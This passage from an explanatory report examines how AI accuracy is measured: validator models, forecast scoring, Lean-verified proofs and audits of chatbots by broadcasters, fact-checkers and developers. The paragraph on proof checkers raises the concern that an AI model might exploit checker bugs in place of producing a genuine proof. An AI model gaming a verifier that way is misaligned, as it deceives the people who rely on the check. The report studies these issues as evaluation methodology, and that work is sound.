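Language models called validators then screened the answers. A typical validator guessed what question an answer responded to and compared that guess with the real question, looked for errors of fact and logic, and then judged whether the answer was correct. An answer had to pass every stage, usually several times.

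The researchers still needed questions with known answers to measure the validators' errors, so they used 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The published percentages imply that only 65 of the 500 were right. The most precise validator accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected the other 49 right ones. Its accuracy of 85.4% was slightly below the 87% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. It was still useful for screening, because 40% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 13% of all 500.

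The validators accepted answers from the best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, on 15% of the unsolved questions. They accepted an answer from at least one model on 144 questions. People checked 91 of these and confirmed correct answers to ten. The true share of questions answered correctly may be higher, since it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Invented references were a common fault that the validators missed.

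These figures are from 2025, and newer models should solve more of the questions. The ranking of the models also depended on the choice of validator, which is a more lasting problem. Each of four models came first under at least one of six validators. Nie and colleagues therefore rank models only by answers that people have verified. Their public website lets experts keep adding verdicts, much as Audit-then-Score lets its references change.

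### Forecasts and waiting

A forecast can't be checked against a correct answer until the outcome is known. An evaluator can then use an ordinary scoring rule such as the Brier score, treating the forecast probability as the stated confidence.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives 70% to a series of such events and another always says 50%. The first loses an average of 0.21 points per question, compared with 0.25 for the second. It takes about 84 independent questions for that expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If the questions are about 2035, nobody can finish the test before then, so Fluri and colleagues checked forecasts for consistency instead.

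Testing forecasts on past events avoids waiting for outcomes, but a model may have learned those outcomes in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and repeated the analysis on 414 that showed no sign of such leaks. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 on the full set and 0.78 on the smaller one, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Peer prediction could reward shared errors like these, but they can be detected by checking forecasts against actual outcomes.

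Some predictions never get a fair test. If a judge jails a suspect because a model predicts the suspect will commit another crime, nobody learns whether they would have committed it.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has a much stronger check, but only for claims that people can state in a formal language. The opening date of the Marrow Bridge, for example, can't be proved from axioms. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". A computer tests every step against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, how persuasive it is, or whether any reader understands it.

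On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct after confirming four things:

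1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept every step of the proof.

The machine checks were quick, but understanding the proof takes longer. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his machine checks finished on November 21 with no errors. A day later, his readable guide to the argument had reached 265 pages but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

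A checker is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models found several bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers that year, and that people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had seen no model do this unless asked to. He responded with con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

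None of these programs can check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

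The code may also prove less than the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. According to the same post, in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

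The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually safe case because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had also described the statement 20 months before the proof appeared. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is harder to confirm. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions carefully. The author argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

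## Audits of assistants in public use

Lean can check very few of the answers people get from a chatbot. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and researchers have therefore put questions to public assistants and marked the replies, to find out how often the assistants mislead their users. Such an audit tests everything that shapes an answer, including the search tool, the company's hidden instructions and whichever model the free version uses at the time. Developers run similar tests, and only they can see what their users really ask.

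### Journalists mark answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest of these audits with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters chose questions that audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and began each with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists from the same broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers.

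The journalists checked whether each answer was accurate, whether its sources supported its claims, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave enough context for a non-expert. They rated each answer on each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). So more than half of the answers with a significant issue (25% of all answers) had no significant problem with accuracy. One assistant accounted for much of the total.

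| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Some of Gemini's answers failed in several ways at once. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news and changed the wording. It also linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information in the answer.

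The BBC had run a smaller audit earlier in 2025 and found significant issues in 51% of answers. In its part of the larger audit, the share fell to 37%. That figure is based on about 120 answers (30 questions put to four assistants), so its margin of error is about nine points either way. The project team had also changed the questions to suit an international audience and switched to the free versions of the products. The assistants probably did improve, but it is uncertain by how much. They also refused a smaller share of questions, 17 of 3,113 (0.5%), compared with 3% in the first BBC audit.

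### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, the charity's staff marked the repeated replies to 22 of the questions by hand. They used five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratic questions.

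Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. But some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current. CitizenQuery-UK, the test based on government web pages, anticipates the same problem in its own stored answers. Several chatbots gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found similar overgeneralisation in travel advice. Copilot, for example, wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed.

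If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while ten weeks of daily tests should produce about seven wrong answers. By repeating its 22 questions, Full Fact learns much more about how chatbots answer them, but nothing about how they answer other questions. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in general.

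In an earlier trial, Full Fact chose questions likely to cause errors. From February 2026, its reporters took false claims circulating online, wrote a neutral question about each, and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing a fact check. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window was real. Full Fact did not publish the number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

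The reporters asked again after publishing. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer, but two Gemini models still identified a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then incorrectly answered that he was not the mayor.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the trial. Full Fact had reached the models through an API, a channel for software developers, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. That is a fair objection to using the trial to judge how well the models recognise fake images, but a model that can't open a picture should say so instead of calling it genuine.

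Google said that two of the problems were out-of-date models and an unrepresentative channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when Full Fact's articles were already online for Gemini to find. The retest therefore shows that the public product can use a published fact check, but not what it would have told someone on the day a claim began to spread.

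### NewsBench and its model graders

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a much larger audit from 2026, with 3,136 prompts and 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Former politicians, economists, journalists and security officials from both American parties helped define a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted a set of model graders until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and used them to grade all the answers.

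The graders found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers. The rates were 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Many were small errors in specific details, such as a share price off by a few dollars. Others were large, as when Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%. The approved average increase was about 22%.

A grader that agrees with experts on 86% of its verdicts can overstate or understate an error rate by at most 14 points. Forum AI's summary doesn't establish that the 86% applies to verdicts on accuracy and to each chatbot separately. If it does, the experts would have found errors in at most 23% of ChatGPT's answers and at least 27% of Claude's. ChatGPT would still rank ahead of Claude and Grok, but Gemini could rank anywhere.

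Forum AI's headline finding is that an answer about the American midterm elections has a 90% chance of a material flaw, which can be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. On topics relevant to voters, about a third of answers contained a factual error. If the two figures cover roughly the same answers, more than half of the answers were flawed but had no factual error.

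The separate scores also show that good sources are weak evidence of a true answer. Claude had the highest average score for source quality but also the second-highest rate of factual errors. In one answer, it attributed two quotations to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier. NPR, the American public broadcaster, had correctly attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

Permission also affects how often a chatbot cites a particular outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, notes that the BBC forbids AI companies to collect its pages without authorisation, so a chatbot whose developer complies will cite the BBC less, however well it searches. The audit covered six of the BBC's regional services, only one of which publishes in English, yet nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English.

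### Experts in fifteen countries

Most audits focus on Europe or the United States. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) examined the free versions of eight chatbots in 15 countries, including Egypt, India, Indonesia and Peru. The researchers picked two sensitive topics in each country, such as caste in India and healthcare in Romania. One group of experts wrote or checked a paragraph on each topic. A second group used these paragraphs as background and scored the chatbots' descriptions from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

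The chatbots did well on neutrality and tone. Their average factuality scores ranged from 3.75 to 4.38 across countries, and the experts' comments suggest that omissions were a larger problem than false statements. On Romania, the chatbots correctly described low spending and staff shortages but mostly left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate public debate there. On Egypt, they described tightly controlled elections but varied in how clearly they explained the methods of control, such as disqualifying candidates and jailing challengers.

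Small differences between countries mean little. The published country averages are all consistent with multiples of one sixteenth, as expected if each is the average of 16 whole-number scores, one per chatbot per topic. Brazil's lead over Canada in factuality, 4.38 to 4.25, would then be a total of two points across 16 scores.

In Dragomir and colleagues' audit, Grok had the highest overall average (4.59) and Gemini the second highest (4.35). But Grok had the most answers with errors in NewsBench, and Gemini did worst in the EBU's audit. The audits used different versions of the assistants and different questions, but their scoring rules alone could reverse a ranking. Dragomir and colleagues averaged four criteria, none of which covers citations, the main reason for Gemini's poor result in the EBU's audit. Under their method, a paragraph that scores 2 for factuality and 5 for everything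 else averages 4.25, which is higher than a paragraph that scores 4 throughout.

### OpenAI's tests on ordinary conversations

Developers can test their models on the kinds of questions users ask. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. It used a grading model with web access to look for factual errors, then calculated two rates. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that contain an error, and the response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one major error.

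OpenAI presents the results as charts. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* gives hallucination rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering. OpenAI describes the model as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, which is a much more modest claim than that headline.

The two rates differ because a response contains many claims, each of which can be wrong. If a response has n claims, each wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

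1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.8%, the chance of at least one error reaches 5.8% when n is about 7.4. By the same formula, an answer with 50 claims would have a 33% chance of containing an error, and a research report with 200 claims an 80% chance. A model can therefore get more than 99% of its claims right and still make an error in most of its long reports.

The calculation treats the two rates as covering the same errors, but only the claim-level rate includes minor errors. Seven claims per response is therefore a minimum. In 100 responses, about 5.8 have a major error, so there must be at least 5.8 wrong claims. If 0.8% of all claims are wrong, the 100 responses contain at least 725 claims, or just over seven each. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. If only half of the errors were major, the independence formula would give about 15 claims per response.

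An earlier set of results shows how far off the formula can be. A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the average number of correct claims per response, so readers can work out the total number of claims and compare the formula's prediction with the reported rate.

| Model | Wrong claims | Claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent | Responses with a major error, reported |
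|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The predictions are three to six times the reported rates. Some of the gap must come from responses whose only errors were minor. Errors may also cluster, because a model that misidentifies a person will probably get that person's birthplace and career wrong too. The chart doesn't separate these explanations, so readers can't use it to work out how many responses had no errors.

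OpenAI's tests also change over time. In the August 2025 chart, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of responses. According to Aigazine, the December results for the same model were 1.1% and 7.3%. The first rate fell by about three quarters while the second rose by about half, which is very unlikely unless the prompts, the grader or the method of counting claims changed. Comparing results within one of these charts is much safer than comparing them between charts.

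OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reports that 93.9% of the model's answers with web search were "without errors", compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.1. Without search, the figures were 88.0% and 87.3%. GPT-5.1 with search therefore had errors in 8.8% of its answers. According to Aigazine, the system card gives the same figure for the share of its responses with a major error. So "without errors" probably means without major errors, though the announcement gives readers no reason to suspect this.

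Longer answers can offset an improvement in accuracy. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4. Its responses contained an error only 3% less often, however, because it made more claims. If the first figure means 23% fewer errors per claim, and errors are independent, the model made about a quarter more claims per response. A user therefore gets more correct information from each response but is almost as likely to read something false.

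### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's other main test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error in its reply and how often it repeated the reported error. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that error rates should be much higher on these conversations than in ordinary use.

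This test helps check whether a known problem has gone away, but it can favor a new model over an old one. Suppose two models are equally accurate, each gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and they share 40 of those errors. On a test made up of the first model's 100 errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%. The size of Astra's advantage depends on how many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models".

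The conversations also include only errors that users noticed. Users are less likely to report a confident falsehood about an unfamiliar subject, just as crowdworkers missed most of the errors in confident answers. A model could improve on flagged conversations while making as many convincing errors as before.

Announcements often give only the relative improvement. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations. Halving the error rate could mean a drop from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and the difference matters to a patient relying on the answers.

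The word "hallucination" can mislead too. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an internal hallucination benchmark on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. These figures seem to measure false statements a model makes about its own abilities, rather than errors about the world, since OpenAI also reports there that Astra was three times less likely to misrepresent its abilities.

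### Why the headline rates can't be compared

The published rates run from below 1% to 90%, but they count different things in different samples.

| Test | How it chose questions | Who judged | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Typical of ChatGPT use | Model with web access | Claims with any error | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Typical of ChatGPT use | Model with web access | Responses with a major error | 5.8% |
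| EBU | Audience questions about news | Broadcasters' journalists | Answers with a significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| Forum AI | News, politics and consumer topics | Models matched to experts | Answers with any factual error | 30% |
| EBU | Audience questions about news | Broadcasters' journalists | Answers with any significant issue | 45% |
| Forum AI | Midterm elections | Models matched to experts | Answers with any material flaw | 90% |
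| Dragomir and colleagues | Contested civic topics | Regional and subject experts | Average factuality, by country | 3.75–4.38 of 5 |
| Full Fact, early trial | False claims in circulation | Fact-checkers | Major errors | 39 errors |

The EBU's results depended heavily on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The rate averaged 44% across the six questions with the most problems and 15% across the six with the fewest. The assistants and the journalists were the same throughout, so an auditor could have nearly tripled the rate by choosing different questions.

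None of the outside audits used a random sample of what people ask chatbots. The EBU's questions came from real audiences, but its team selected them, and all were about the news. Dragomir and colleagues chose contested subjects, and Full Fact's early trial used claims that were already fooling people. These choices make sense for finding serious failures, since a random sample might contain very few questions about a faked photograph. But the resulting rates, like scores on reference tests built from hard questions, don't describe everyday use.

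Some error rates seem to conflict only because they use different units. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 with web browsing on news and four other subjects, while Forum AI found errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI's figure is a rate per claim, a 1% error rate would put a mistake in about 9% of answers that each contain nine independent claims. The figures are compatible, though the close match may be a coincidence because the tests used different prompts and probably different models.

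Combining accuracy with sourcing causes a similar confusion. An answer that gives the right number of World Cup hosts without a link can fail the EBU's sourcing criterion. The broadcasters have good reason to measure sourcing, because a chatbot that attributes a false claim to the BBC damages trust in the BBC too. The citation measures described earlier separate support from truth, and the EBU also publishes separate rates for accuracy and sourcing. But the 45% combines them, so quoting it as the share of false answers is a mistake.

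### Missing human baselines

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same questions. The EBU found at least minor issues in 81% of answers, but its published comparison covers only assistants. If journalists from one broadcaster had marked short, unsigned answers by journalists from another, they might have found insufficient context in many of them too. Dragomir and colleagues came closest to such a comparison, because some of their evaluators scored the experts' paragraphs for calibration, but the study reports only the chatbots' scores. A human baseline is feasible, since physicians answered the same cases as the models in HealthBench Professional.

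The right baseline depends on the decision. A newspaper deciding whether to let a chatbot answer readers' questions needs to know how well its staff would answer them. Someone at home would more likely use a search engine or ask a friend, and no audit here measured how often doing so leads to a false belief. Individual errors still matter without a baseline. A false statement about who can claim a benefit may cost someone money even if an official would have made the same mistake.

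Audits also go out of date as the assistants change. The EBU's answers date from mid-2025, and Dragomir and colleagues collected theirs the same year. Forum AI's examples include GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. The older results are weak evidence of how often today's assistants are wrong, and Google is right to object when people treat an old model as its current product. But companies update their assistants faster than outsiders can recruit experts and mark thousands of answers by hand. Full Fact plans further reports over the coming year, which should show whether particular errors persist after updates.

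### Who marks the answers

OpenAI chooses the prompts for its tests, supplies the grader and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, because the conversations are private. The company acknowledges that its graders make errors. If the grader caught only 60% of the responses with major errors and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 5.8% would mean a true rate of 9.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card doesn't give a detection rate for this grader.

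Full Fact argues that AI companies "should not be marking their own homework", and says the head of Microsoft AI also wants auditors from outside the companies. Outside auditors have interests too. The EBU's members want more control over how chatbots use their reporting, and they worry about losing readers to chatbots. The EBU's journalists also judged how assistants treated their own employers' work. Full Fact hopes its benchmark will fill a gap in public oversight, and Forum AI is promoting its own grading technology.

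These interests don't make the results wrong, and the EBU and Full Fact publish examples that readers can check. Outsiders still have to guess which questions people ask, though. OpenAI can use real conversations, but it has a commercial reason to prefer low error rates. An independent team could avoid both problems by grading the answers in a random sample of de-identified conversations, without seeing the verdicts of OpenAI's grader.
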